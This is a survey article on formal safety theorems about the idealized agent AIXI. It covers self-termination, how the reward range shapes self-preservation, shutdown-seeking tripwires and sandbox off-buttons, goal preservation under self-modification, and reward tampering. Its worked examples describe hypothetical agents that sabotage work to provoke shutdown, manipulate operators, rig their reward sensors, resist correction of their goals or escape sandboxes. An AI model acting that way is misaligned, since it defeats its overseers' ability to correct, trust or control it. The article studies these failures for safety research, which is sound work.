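# Formal safety results for universal agents from Marcus Hutter's group, 2016–2022

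## The universal agent AIXI and why its safety was studied

Universal artificial intelligence is a mathematical theory of how an agent should act in a world it does not yet understand. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000. Its central model, AIXI, is an ideal agent that treats every computable world as a possibility, gives simpler worlds more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it. In the current textbook, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024) call AIXI the "theoretical gold standard for intelligent behavior" and devote one part of the book to computable approximations and another to safety.

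Between 2016 and 2022, Hutter, his students at the Australian National University (ANU), and a few collaborators elsewhere used this theory to prove theorems about safety. They asked how an ideal agent would treat its own termination and its reward signal, how dangerous its exploration would be, and how much a human adviser could help.

Hutter worked full time at the ANU until 2019 and has since held an honorary post there. According to the biography in the book by Hutter and colleagues, he is now a senior researcher at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. Several of his students also joined DeepMind. Elliot Catt took a doctorate in universal AI and joined the laboratory, and a report by Everitt and Hutter (2018) lists Tom Everitt at both the ANU and DeepMind. Jan Leike finished his thesis on general reinforcement learning in 2016. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide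 in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied how AIXI reasons about its own death; Jarryd Martin was then at the ANU. Michael Cohen, the lead author of most of the later papers, listed an Oxford address in Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, which presented BoMAI, an agent confined to a sealed room. Badri Vellambi was at the University of Cincinnati. Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher at Oxford, joined Cohen and Hutter for the 2022 paper on reward.

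### Actions, percepts and value

The theory belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns from a numerical reward. At each time step t, the agent takes an action a_t and the environment returns a percept e_t, which consists of an observation o_t and a reward r_t. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. A policy π maps the history to the next action. A world-model ν is a hypothesis about the environment that gives a probability for each possible next percept, based on the history and the chosen action. The true environment μ is the world-model that generates the agent's percepts.

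Much of reinforcement learning assumes that the current state of the world contains everything relevant to what comes next (the Markov property). Hutter dropped this assumption. In his setting, a door may open at step 5,000 only because the agent pressed a switch at step 3. But a full history never occurs twice, so the agent cannot learn by returning to the same situation and trying something else.

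The value of a policy in a world-model is the reward that the agent can expect from following it. In the notation of Martin and colleagues, with γ_k for the discount on the reward at step k:

V(π, ν | history) = (1/Γ_t) × expected sum of γ_k r_k, for k = t, t+1, t+2, …

Here Γ_t is the sum of the discounts from step t onwards, and dividing by it keeps the value on the same scale as a single reward. An agent that knew μ would only have to find the policy with the highest value in μ. This idealized agent is called AIμ, and it is useful in proofs for separating the effects of an agent's goal from those of its ignorance.

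### Learning by weighing world-models

An agent that does not know μ can keep a countable list of candidate world-models and attach to each a weight w_ν, its current degree of belief. Averaging the candidates by these weights gives the Bayes mixture ξ:

ξ(e | history, a) = sum over ν of w_ν × ν(e | history, a)

After each percept, the agent updates its weights by Bayes' rule. It multiplies each candidate's weight by ν(e)/ξ(e), the probability the candidate assigned to the percept divided by the probability the mixture assigned to it. Candidates that predicted the percept better than average gain weight, and the others lose it. A weight of zero stays at zero, so every candidate must start above it. A world-model missing from the list can't gain weight either, and *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) warns that Bayesian agents typically work well only if their list contains the true environment.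 The agent that maximizes value in the mixture is called AIξ.

AIXI is AIξ with the longest list of world-models that the theory can handle and a particular set of starting weights. The list holds every world-model whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. Each world-model ν starts with weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes ν, so each additional bit halves the weight. This formalizes Occam's razor by giving simpler world-models more weight. The weights are called the Solomonoff prior, after Ray Solomonoff, who proposed it for prediction in 1964.

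For example, an agent might have two buttons and two world-models, A and B. The agent knows that the right button gives a reward of 1 half the time. Model A takes 2 bits to write down and says the left button gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.2, while model B takes 3 bits and puts that probability at 0.8. The models' weights of 1/4 and 1/8, rescaled to sum to 1, become 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B. The mixture therefore assigns the left button a 2/3 × 0.2 + 1/3 × 0.8 = 0.4 chance of giving the reward, less than the right button's 0.5.

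Suppose the agent presses left anyway and receives the reward. This outcome had probability 0.2 under A and 0.4 under the mixture, so A's weight halves to 1/3 and B's doubles to 2/3. The predicted probability of reward from the left button rises to 0.6, which makes left the better choice. A second reward from pressing left lowers A's weight to 1/9 and raises the prediction to about 0.73.

Whether the agent presses left first depends on how far ahead it plans. With two presses to go, trying left first is worth 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.94, and pressing right twice is worth 1.00. With four to go, trying left first is worth about 2.05, compared with 2.00 for pressing right every time, because a win would reveal a better button while there is still time to use it. AIXI explores only for this reason. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Hutter co-authored, points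 out that AIXI needs no novelty bonus and stops exploring once it is certain enough about its environment.

AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent earns more reward on average across all computable environments, using the Solomonoff weights, though other agents can earn more in particular environments.

### Why the probabilities may sum to less than 1

Building the mixture requires a list of world-models, each of which comes from a program. Some programs output a few percepts and then run forever without outputting another. No algorithm can tell in general which programs will do this (a form of the halting problem). Wyeth and Hutter (2025) explain in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that these programs therefore can't be filtered out, so Hutter's construction keeps them.

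If a program delivers a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise enters an endless loop, its probabilities for the next percept sum to 0.7. Mathematicians call such an assignment a semimeasure, and the missing 0.3 is the semimeasure loss. AIXI's mixture ξ contains programs of this kind, so it is a semimeasure too. Solomonoff rescaled the probabilities at every step to sum to 1, but Wyeth and Hutter see no canonical way to redistribute the lost probability, let alone one that a program could still approximate from below. Martin and colleagues instead interpret the loss as the agent's estimate of the probability that it is about to die.

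### Traps

A learning algorithm usually comes with a bound on its regret, the reward it loses by not knowing the best policy from the start. No useful bound exists for AIXI's class of environments. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, repeats an example from Hutter's 2005 book. In environment μ₁, action α leads to hell, with reward 0 forever, and β leads to heaven, with reward 1 forever. In μ₂, α leads to heaven and β leads to hell. An agent can't tell which environment it is in when it makes its first choice. If it picks α with probability p, its regret after m steps is on average pm in μ₁ and (1 − p)m in μ₂. At least one of these is m/2 or more, so regret grows in proportion to time in at least one of the two environments.

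Hell is a trap, a situation from which the agent can never return to good outcomes. The example has only two environments, but no policy can guarantee good outcomes in both. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adds that many algorithms with proven regret bounds would enter every trap they meet, because they sometimes act at random.

Theorists have dealt with the difficulty in several ways. Some assume that it doesn't arise. Leike, for example, uses a recoverability condition, under which an agent that switches to the best policy at any time recovers most of the value, and recovers more of it the later it switches. Others use a weaker standard, which requires only that the agent eventually do as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) shows that even an agent that has entered hell meets this standard, because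 every action there is equally good. Cohen's later agents let a trusted human choose some of the actions.

Traps that exist only in the agent's beliefs also matter. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a "dogmatic prior", found by Leike and Hutter in 2015, under which AIXI starts out nearly sure that any departure from some fixed policy will bring reward 0 forever. As long as the fixed policy earns some reward, AIXI has no reason to test this belief, and it may never learn to act well. The result depends on the programming language used to measure K in bits, which the theory does not specify. In the LessWrong discussion *new intro textbook on aixi*, one commenter recommends the 2024 textbook and notes that, because of this work, it is less optimistic about convergence than Hutter's earlier book.

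### Shutdown and reward

Two worries about reward-maximizing agents prompted the safety papers. One is that an agent may resist being switched off. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that systems with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves, since a system can't pursue its goal once it is switched off. Cohen and colleagues generalize his thesis, arguing that an agent with a goal is likely to seek power, "a position from which it is easier to achieve arbitrary goals". Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong treated shutdown as a design problem in *Corrigibility* (2015). They looked for a goal that would make an agent shut down when humans press a button, without giving it an incentive to prevent or cause the press. None of the candidates they examined met all their requirements. Martin and colleagues named this shutdown problem in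 their 2016 presentation slides as a reason for studying the death of agents.

The other worry is that an agent may seize its reward. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), imagined agents modelled on AIXI with access to a "delusion box", which lets them rewrite their own observations and rewards. A reward maximizer uses the box, and then its only remaining task is to survive, so the two worries are connected. An agent that seeks knowledge does not use the box, because false observations teach it nothing. Cohen and colleagues trace the problem to reinforcement learning's reliance on the intended task bringing more reward than anything else the agent could do. An agent that can take control of the people and machines that deliver its reward breaks that condition. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*,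 concluded that reinforcement learning does not work well for generally intelligent agents and proposed an alternative, the first of several formal treatments of corrupted reward.

### What a proof about an uncomputable agent is worth

In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter calls AIXI "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm". At best, a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on a nearly optimal action, but it cannot determine when the guesses have settled. Proofs about AIXI are still possible because they need only the definition. A typical theorem shows that any policy that maximizes value in a given mixture will behave in a certain way in every environment of a given class. Many of these theorems are asymptotic, so they describe behavior in the limit of unlimited time and guarantee nothing about any particular date.

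Cohen and colleagues defend the method by comparison with minimax, a game-playing procedure that follows every line of play to its end and assumes that each side always makes its best move. Minimax would play perfect chess, but no computer could finish the calculation. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go, replaces the full search with a partial one and a learned judgement of positions, and in their words "one cannot conceive of AlphaZero before minimax". They add that "future AI" is too informal a notion to prove anything about, so analysis has to start from a well-defined algorithm, even an intractable one. AIXI also has modest approximations. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration, describes one called MC-AIXI-CTW, which replaces the list of all programs with a mixture of simple statistical models.

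A property of the ideal agent may not survive approximation. Minimax never loses from a winning position, but AlphaZero, which approximates it, has no such guarantee. This hardly matters in a game, because programmers can study the losses and improve the program. Cohen and colleagues say that such tinkering is no answer to existentially dangerous failures, and the comparison with games is weakest there. Martin and colleagues concede that future computable agents may behave in ways their analysis misses. AIXI is also uncomputable, so none of the world-models it considers contains AIXI itself, whereas a real machine is part of its world and runs on a processor that someone can unplug.

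Present AI systems did not grow out of this theory. Genewein and colleagues compare it to thermodynamics, which is not a guide to building a modern engine. They suggest that training a very large model to predict text may approximate the predicting half of AIXI, with planning still to be added, but they call their arguments neither complete nor conclusive.

The doubt matters more for the group's proofs of safety than for its proofs of danger. A proof that an ideal reward maximizer would seize control of its reward shows that better learning and planning cannot by themselves cure the problem, whether or not anyone ever builds AIXI. A proof that some ideal agent is safe gives much less assurance about a real machine, because it may depend on exact maximization, a list of candidate environments that includes the true one, and unlimited time to learn.

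## Death and self-termination in universal agents

Martin and colleagues interpreted the probability missing from AIXI's mixture as the chance that the agent dies, and worked out what this implies for an agent's behavior. They studied AIμ, which knows the true environment, and AIξ and AIXI, which have to learn about it.

### Two definitions of death

Suppose the history so far is h and the agent takes action a. The instantaneous measure loss of a world-model ν is

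L_ν(h, a) = 1 − sum over e of ν(e | h, a)

where the sum covers every possible next percept e. If ν gives probability 0.6 to a percept with reward 1 and 0.3 to a percept with reward 0, the loss is 0.1. In the true environment μ, the loss is the probability that no percept arrives, and Martin and colleagues define death as this event. A policy turns a history that ends in a percept into an action, so an agent that receives no percept can't act again. The definition can express any pattern of risk, since for every sequence of death probabilities there is a semimeasure with exactly those losses.

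Theorists can also model death as a trap called a death-state, in which the agent receives the same percept forever, whatever it does. Only the reward in that percept matters, not the observation, because the reward determines how good or bad death is compared with everything else.

To connect the two definitions, Martin and colleagues construct a second environment, μ′, from μ:

- μ′ has one additional percept, the death-percept, which carries reward 0.
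- Every ordinary percept keeps the probability it had in μ.
- The death-percept receives the missing probability, L_μ.
- Once the death-percept has appeared, it returns at every later step with probability 1.

In the example above, the three probabilities are now 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which sum to 1. By Theorem 5, every policy has the same value in μ′ as in μ. The proof splits the expected reward at each future step into the part from ordinary percepts, which is the same in both environments, and the part from the death-percept, which is zero because that percept's reward is 0.

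An agent that uses semimeasures therefore behaves as if death had a reward of 0, although no designer chose that number. It can also plan around death without representing it explicitly, so designers who inspect the agent might find nothing that corresponds to death.

The theorem depends on the definition of value. Martin and colleagues use the recursive definition, which counts every reward the agent receives before it dies. *On the Computability of AIXI* compares it with the older iterative definition from Hutter's 2005 book, which counts only rewards in histories that never end. Suppose action α gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while β gives a tiny reward once and then zero reward forever. An agent using the recursive definition picks α, but one using the iterative definition picks β because α leads to no infinite history and so has value 0. If every action carried a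 10% risk of death at every step, every policy would have an iterative value of 0 and the agent would be indifferent between them.

### How the reward range changes the agent's choice

An AIμ that receives a reward of 0.5 at every step and can switch itself off permanently will keep running, because continuing has value 0.5 on the scale of a single reward and switching off has value 0. Subtracting 1 from every reward lowers the value of continuing to −0.5 but leaves the value of switching off at 0, so the agent switches itself off immediately.

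Theorems 7 and 8 give general results for bounded rewards. If rewards are never negative, AIμ avoids any action that leads to certain, immediate death. If rewards are always negative, AIμ takes such an action whenever one is available. Martin and colleagues exclude situations in which every action has value 0, since the agent then has nothing to decide. Both proofs compare the value of certain death, which is always 0, with the values of the other actions. The same comparison shows that when rewards can be positive or negative, a case neither theorem covers, AIμ chooses certain death whenever every alternative has negative value.

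Adding a constant to every reward can change how the agent ranks policies, because it collects the constant only while it is alive. A positive constant favors policies that keep the agent alive longer, and a negative one favors policies that lead to an earlier death. If the probabilities summed to 1, every policy would collect the constant at every step and the ranking would stay the same. Multiplying all rewards by a positive factor also leaves the ranking unchanged. With a factor of 10, a choice between 0.5 and 0 becomes one between 5 and 0, and a choice between −0.5 and 0 becomes one between −5 and 0, so the agent chooses as before.

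A designer can remove the dependence by adding the death-state to the model explicitly and shifting its reward along with the others. In the example, this lowers the death reward from 0 to −1, which is worse than living at −0.5 a step, so the agent does not terminate itself.

This sensitivity also arises in ordinary reinforcement learning when a task can end early and no later rewards count, although Martin and colleagues present it as a peculiarity of universal agents. A maze-solving program that loses a point at every step has a reason to hurry to the exit, while one that gains a point at every step has a reason to stay in the maze.

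The two theorems cover only cases where death is certain. Wyeth and Hutter describe a small environment, which they call "perilous", where death is only a risk. Action 1 safely gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time it is chosen there is a 1/2 chance that the environment ends before the reward arrives. Rewards are discounted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1, while always choosing action 2 is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3, so an agent that knows this environment chooses action 1.

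Subtracting 0.9 from both rewards leaves 0.1 for action 1 and 1.1 for action 2. The safe policy is now worth 0.1 and the risky one about 0.37, so the agent accepts an even chance of death at every step, although neither reward is negative. The agent switches to the risky policy once the constant subtracted exceeds 0.5. Martin and colleagues say that the reward range in a sense sets the strength of a universal agent's drive for self-preservation, and in this example that strength changes gradually with the constant. A designer who chooses between a scale of 0 to 1 and a scale of −1 to 0 for convenience could change the drive by accident.

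### What a survivor learns about its risk

AIXI does not know the true environment μ, so it can only estimate its risk of death, using the measure loss L_ξ of its mixture ξ. Martin and colleagues call an environment safe if it has no measure loss on any history. In a safe environment, AIXI's estimate tends to the true value, 0 (Theorem 9).

In a risky environment, the true world-model μ competes with a normalized version of itself, μ_norm, which divides the probability of each percept by the total for all percepts so that they sum to 1. μ_norm makes the same predictions as μ about what the agent will see if it survives, but leaves out the possibility of death. Theorem 10 shows that the odds of μ against μ_norm never rise, and that they fall each time the agent survives a step at which μ assigns some probability to death.

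Suppose the environment kills the agent with probability 0.1 at each step and otherwise delivers one fixed percept. The true model μ gives that percept probability 0.9, and μ_norm gives it probability 1. By Bayes' rule, each survived step multiplies the odds of μ against μ_norm by 0.9. Starting at 1, the odds fall to 0.35 after 10 steps, 0.12 after 20, and 0.0097 after 44. If these are the agent's only two world-models, its estimate of the risk at the next step falls from 5% to about 0.1% over those 44 steps, while the true risk stays at 10%.

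No experience can raise the odds again, because only the agent's death would count in favor of μ, and a dead agent cannot update its beliefs. Martin and colleagues describe this as an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because evidence reaches only those in a position to observe it.

The agent's reasoning is nevertheless sound, given its starting beliefs. If 1,000 copies of the agent start in the risky environment and 1,000 in the safe one, about 10 of the first group and all of the second are still running after 44 steps. A survivor that can't tell which group it belongs to should therefore be about 99% confident that it is in the safe environment. The 10 survivors in the risky environment are badly wrong, but they make up only 1% of their group, and more than half of the group died within the first seven steps, before their beliefs had moved far. In this example, the agent's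 odds of being in the risky environment are always its starting odds multiplied by the chance of surviving that long there.

AIXI's prior also favors the environment with the shorter description. If μ_norm took 10 more bits to write down than μ, the odds would start at 1,024 to 1 in favor of μ, and the agent would have to survive 66 steps before they were even.

The abstract of the 2016 paper says that the agent's belief in its own survival increases over time, but Theorem 10 covers only the odds between a world-model and its normalized version. A third model, in which a bomb goes off at step 1,000, makes the same predictions as a safe model until that step, so it keeps its weight relative to the safe model. AIXI's overall estimate of its risk of death can therefore jump at step 1,000.

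### Surviving forever

Theorem 11 concerns AIXI, with its Solomonoff prior, in a computable and risky environment μ. For any sequence of actions, AIXI's estimate of the probability of death tends to 0 as time goes to infinity, with μ-probability 1.

The proof adds up the squared differences between the predictions of ξ and those of μ_norm over all time, weighting each history by its probability under μ. No history is more probable under μ than under μ_norm, so weighting by μ_norm instead can only make the sum larger. Solomonoff's bound shows that this larger sum is at most ln 2 times the Kolmogorov complexity K(μ_norm). The original sum is therefore finite, so its terms tend to 0.

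With a constant 10% risk of death at each step, however, the chance of being alive after n steps is 0.9^n, which tends to 0, so infinite histories have μ-probability 0. The theorem's limit concerns only infinite histories, so the theorem is vacuously true. For the same reason, it would be equally true that the estimate tends to 1/2 with μ-probability 1. The weights in the proof shrink along with the chance of survival, so the terms of the sum would tend to 0 even if surviving agents learned nothing.

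The theorem can apply with positive probability if the risk of death shrinks over time. For example, if the risk is 10% at the first step and halves at every step after that, the agent has about an 81% chance of surviving forever. But the true risk then also tends to 0. This holds in general, because infinite histories have positive probability only where the risks along them add up to a finite total, and such risks must tend to 0. So whenever the theorem applies with positive probability, AIXI's estimate converges to the true risk. The paper's summary, that the estimate vanishes whatever the true probability of death, is misleading on this point.

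The middle step of the proof supports a claim about finite times. Its bound holds when the weights come from μ_norm, and if the risk of death is constant, these weights describe the agents still alive at a given time. If that time is late enough, those agents' estimates of the risk will on average be close to 0, even though each agent still faces a 10% risk at the next step.

The convergence is also on-policy, meaning it applies only to the actions the agent takes. Martin and colleagues conclude that "AIXI learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal." In their cliff example, action a keeps the agent alive and returns a percept, while action a′ sends it over a cliff to certain death. AIXI chooses a every time. A world-model in which the jump is deadly and one in which it is harmless make the same predictions on this history, so their relative odds never change.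 After a million uneventful steps, the agent gives the jump the same chance of killing it as it did at the start.

(Normalization needs some chance of survival to scale up, so a jump that kills with probability 0.99 fits the mathematics better. Surviving one such jump would divide the odds of the deadly model by 100.)

The agent therefore becomes less cautious about dangers it keeps surviving but stays cautious about those it avoids. A threat to shut it down if it entered a forbidden area could deter it indefinitely. If a lottery might shut it down at every step, it would find that threat less credible after each draw it survived.

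### A death-seeking agent as a tripwire

A tripwire is a mechanism that shuts an AI system down when it meets some condition, such as reaching a dangerous level of capability. Usually someone has to specify the condition, and Martin and colleagues doubt that any such condition could withstand a sufficiently intelligent agent. They suggest giving the agent negative rewards so that it seeks death. Once it became competent enough to destroy itself, it would do so instead of improving itself towards superintelligence, and nobody would have to specify or enforce a condition. They call the proposal tentative, and add that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself would be a significant design challenge.

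Their theorems give the proposal little support. Theorem 8 applies to an agent that knows its environment and already has an action that leads to certain death. It does not cover what an agent without such an action would do to get one, such as provoking the people who control the switch.

Suppose an agent receives a reward of −0.1 at each step for good work. If it commits sabotage, it receives −0.9 for one step, and then the operators switch it off. If each reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, working forever is worth −0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = −1. Sabotage is worth −0.9, so the agent chooses sabotage. Soares and his co-authors had raised this kind of objection in *Corrigibility*, arguing that an agent that values shutdown has an incentive to manipulate people into shutting it down.

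An agent that doesn't care whether it is shut down would avoid the problem, but such agents are hard to design. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems which suggest that agents meeting some seemingly innocuous conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even to their own detriment.

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, defend death-seeking agents at length. They propose an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down, placed in an environment where shutdown is difficult. If the designers fear that it will learn to hack, they can put the shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic lock and offer the AI access in return for useful work. The AI then does the work unless it learns to hack, in which case it opens the safe and presses the button.

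They argue that shutdown is much easier to define than a goal such as human flourishing, and that it gives the AI no reason to keep securing its success afterwards. An AI that has made 1,000 paperclips may keep counting them, or make more, in case it miscounted, but after shutdown it would do nothing further. They also cite the negative rewards of Martin and colleagues as a possible remedy for a training failure in which an AI rewarded for pressing a shutdown button may come to value the pressing itself, and disconnect the button so that it can keep pressing it.

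Goldstein and Robinson respond to the manipulation objection by arguing that designers can make misbehavior a poor route to shutdown. Operators might respond to misbehavior with a slow shutdown, which leaves the AI almost off, with too little computing power to do anything more, so honest work would be the better route. If the design failed, the AI would shut down and its designers could try again. This answer is fair for misbehavior that people can recover from, but designers get no second try if the first act of sabotage is catastrophic. Goldstein and Robinson accept that their approach helps little against an AI that behaves well in testing only to get released. They also mention that an AI that regarded all its copies as itself might try to destroy the world to make sure none of them kept running.

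Training could also produce the opposite of the intended behavior. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a scenario in which people want an AI to shut down, so steps towards shutdown are useful. An AI that mistakenly treats these steps as rewarding in themselves has an incentive to stay on and keep collecting reward for them. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an agent that does shut itself down at the first opportunity as fairly safe but not very useful.

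Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, tries to address both problems by giving the AI the primary goal of shutting down and a secondary goal of helping its users. The AI runs inside two nested sandboxes (restricted computing environments) with an off-button between them. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible and the inner one is deliberately weak, so any capability that would worry the designers should offer a quick way out of the inner one. For instance, visiting a particular public website could switch the AI off, so an AI that gained free internet access could shut down immediately.

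Conitzer also sets out what a proof of safety would have to assume for every dangerous level of capability:

- Some lower level is enough to escape from the inner sandbox.
- Developers test an AI between the two levels before they build a stronger one.
- That AI does escape, and presses the button immediately.
- The developers then stop building stronger systems.

If all these assumptions hold, nobody ever builds a dangerous AI, because an earlier system would already have shut down and halted development. Conitzer calls the assumptions rather strong. The first requires someone to foresee every dangerous capability and provide a matching exit, which is much like the specification problem that Martin and colleagues hoped to avoid. The last depends on developers, who might prefer to strengthen the inner sandbox and start again. Conitzer also warns that an AI could find its way out only after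 people had come to depend on it.

### Missing probability as ignorance

The theorems about death assume that missing probability represents a chance of dying. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* still adopts this reading. In December 2025, Wyeth and Hutter called it the mainstream view, but said they knew of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a real chance of death. A program can stall for reasons unrelated to the agent's safety.

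They instead treat the missing probability as ignorance. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.7 to a reward of 1 and stops predicting in the remaining 0.3 of cases. That 0.3 could belong to any outcome, so the model corresponds to a set of probability distributions, called a credal set. The set contains every distribution that gives each event at least the probability the model gives it.

An agent with a set of distributions needs a rule for choosing among actions. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, a generalization of expected value. For the semimeasures they consider, it equals the lowest expected utility under any distribution in the set. The agent then picks the policy for which this value is highest.

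If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation gives a reward of 0 forever. The recursive definition of value already treats death this way, and Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two values are equal. An AIXI with rewards from 0 to 1 therefore behaves the same way under either interpretation.

The agent's choices can change with other reward ranges. In the perilous environment, the only rewards are 1 and 2. On the death reading, the agent receives nothing after the environment ends, so always choosing the risky action 2 is worth 2/3. This is less than the 1 from always choosing action 1, so the agent chooses the safe action. On the ignorance reading, it expects at least 1 at every step, which raises the value of always choosing action 2 to 4/3, and the agent chooses action 2 every time.

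With negative rewards, the death and ignorance readings lead to opposite choices. If the possible rewards of the AIμ with the off-switch range from 0 to 1, subtracting 1 changes the range to −1 to 0 and the reward for carrying on from 0.5 to −0.5. Switching off is worth 0 on the death reading, so the agent does it, but on the ignorance reading it counts as −1 at every step, the worst possible continuation, so the agent stays on. Under the ignorance reading, adding a constant to the rewards doesn't change any choice, because the worst reward shifts with the others. The agent therefore doesn't show the death-seeking behavior of Theorem 8, and a tripwire that relied on negative rewards would not work on it.

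Martin and colleagues took the agreement between their two definitions of death as a sign that they had captured something general. They wrote that if the definitions had predicted different behavior, one might worry that the results reflected the choice of model. The ignorance reading is some reason for that worry, at least for the results about the reward range.

The calculation in Theorem 10 still holds on this reading, but it is no longer about death. A world-model that gives no prediction a tenth of the time loses posterior weight relative to one that always gives a prediction, so the agent learns which models to rely on.

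The new reading also has a technical advantage. Wyeth and Hutter want to replace AIXI's sum of rewards with other utility functions, and they show that for a wide class of these functions, a program can approximate the Choquet value from below. On the death reading, this kind of approximation is generally impossible when rewards can be negative. The advantage is modest, because the existing results on approximating AIXI need only a weaker property.

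Wyeth and Hutter call their analysis exploratory. They note that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst, and that a principled way to redistribute the missing probability might work better. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a post introducing the paper, Wyeth writes that any application to safety would come much later, and that he doesn't expect it to be easy to write down a utility function for AIXI that is both safe and useful.

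## Self-modification and corrupted rewards, 2016–2019

The work on death held the agent's goal fixed. A machine that is part of its own world might also rewrite its program, including the part that defines its goal. Omohundro argued in 2008 that such a machine would have a reason to keep its goal, because a future self with a different goal would be less likely to achieve the present one. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned this argument into theorems about ideal agents and found that whether it holds depends on how the agent calculates value.

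### Three ways to value a changed goal

The agents in these theorems maximize a utility function, which gives every history a number from 0 to 1. Reward is the special case in which the utility of a history is its latest reward. Each action has two parts, a move in the world and a choice of the utility function for the next step. The agent can keep its present function or replace it with any other, at any time, so the model deliberately overstates what a real machine could do. Everitt and colleagues measure success by the original utility function, u₁, and compare three value functions:

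- The hedonistic value function scores each future step with the utility function the agent will have by then.
- The ignorant value function scores the future with the current utility function and assumes that the current policy will keep choosing the actions.
- The realistic value function also uses the current utility function, but it predicts the actions that the modified agent would choose.

Their example is a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface. It can type a command that changes its utility function to one that equals 1 in every situation. Suppose good play earns an average of 0.6 per step as measured by u₁, careless play earns 0.1, and each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. An agent whose utility is always 1 has no reason to play well, so suppose it plays carelessly after the change.

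| Value function | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it to "always 1" |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 |

The 1.5 consists of 0.6 for one last good move and 0.9 for the careless play that follows.

The theorems generalize the table. For a hedonistic agent, switching to a utility function that is 1 everywhere gives the highest possible value, so the switch is always optimal. Everitt and colleagues worry that such an agent would then care only about surviving to enjoy its utility, though they concede that it might not mind being shut down. An ignorant agent assigns the same value to modifying itself and not modifying itself, so it may make itself useless by accident.

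If a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts also acts optimally by u₁. The proof is by induction. Suppose the current policy is optimal and the agent could replace it with one that would act worse after some percept. The agent gives every percept a positive probability, so the replacement would have a lower expected utility than the current policy, and an optimal policy would not make the change. The agent may still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster. Bill Hibbard had shown in 2012 that at least one optimal policy does not modify itself, whereas this theorem covers all optimal policies. The result is on-policy, so a later policy could still act badly after histories that never occur.

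The designer has to supply a u₁ that captures what people want and an agent that can predict the effects of its own modifications. The theorem also assumes that neither the agent's utility nor its predictions depend on the record of past modifications.

Goal preservation is a drawback if u₁ is wrong, because the agent will resist correction. If the designers intend the utility function to change as the agent learns, a realistic agent has a reason to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. It may also remove any built-in exploration, since exploring usually lowers expected utility. The theorem doesn't rule out the chess agent altering the board program to report wins, which would corrupt the utility function's input but leave the function itself intact.

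### Reward as evidence about a utility function

Seizing the reward instead of doing the task is called reward intervention, wireheading or reward tampering. Everitt and Hutter addressed it in a companion paper. In their model, an evaluator looks at the state s of the world and issues a reward u\*(s), where u\* is the true utility function. The agent doesn't know u\*. Its sensors report a reward r, which equals u\*(s) unless the agent has altered the sensors. In value reinforcement learning, the agent treats r as evidence about u\* and tries to maximize u\*.

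The agent has two sets of beliefs. B predicts the state that an action will lead to and the reward that the sensors will report there. C assigns a probability to each candidate utility function u. It therefore also implies a probability for each reward that honest sensors would report:

C(r | s) = sum of C(u) over every u with u(s) = r

Once the agent sees reward r in state s, it rules out every candidate that gives s a different utility.

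Treating reward as evidence does not by itself stop an agent from tampering with its sensors. Suppose the agent gives probability 2/3 to ordinary chess, in which a loss is worth −1, and 1/3 to a reversed game in which a loss is worth 1. A neutral position is worth 0 in both. The agent could lose on purpose and rig its sensors to report a reward of 1. Seeing that reward after a loss would make it certain that it was playing the reversed game. The plan therefore has value 1, compared with 0 for staying neutral. In general, this agent gives every action the same value as an ordinary reward maximizer does.

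Everitt and Hutter therefore restrict the agent's actions. It may take an action only if B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every reward r and every state s that the action might lead to. That is, its sensors must be as likely to report each reward as an honest evaluator would be to issue it. The plan is forbidden because the fixed sensors report 1 with certainty, while C gives that reward probability 1/3. Losing with honest sensors is allowed but has value 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent stays neutral.

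The proof follows from Bayes' rule. The agent's expected belief in u after acting is

sum over r of B(r | s) × C(u) × C(r | s, u) / C(r | s)

where C(r | s, u) is 1 if u(s) = r and 0 otherwise. When B and C agree, they cancel and the sum equals C(u), the belief that the agent started with. No permitted action can push its beliefs in a direction that the agent could predict in advance. The value of an action then depends only on the states it leads to and on C(u), not on the reported reward. The agent still learns from the reward it actually sees. In the same way, a person can learn something by opening a fridge, but the decision to open it does not make milk more likely to be inside.

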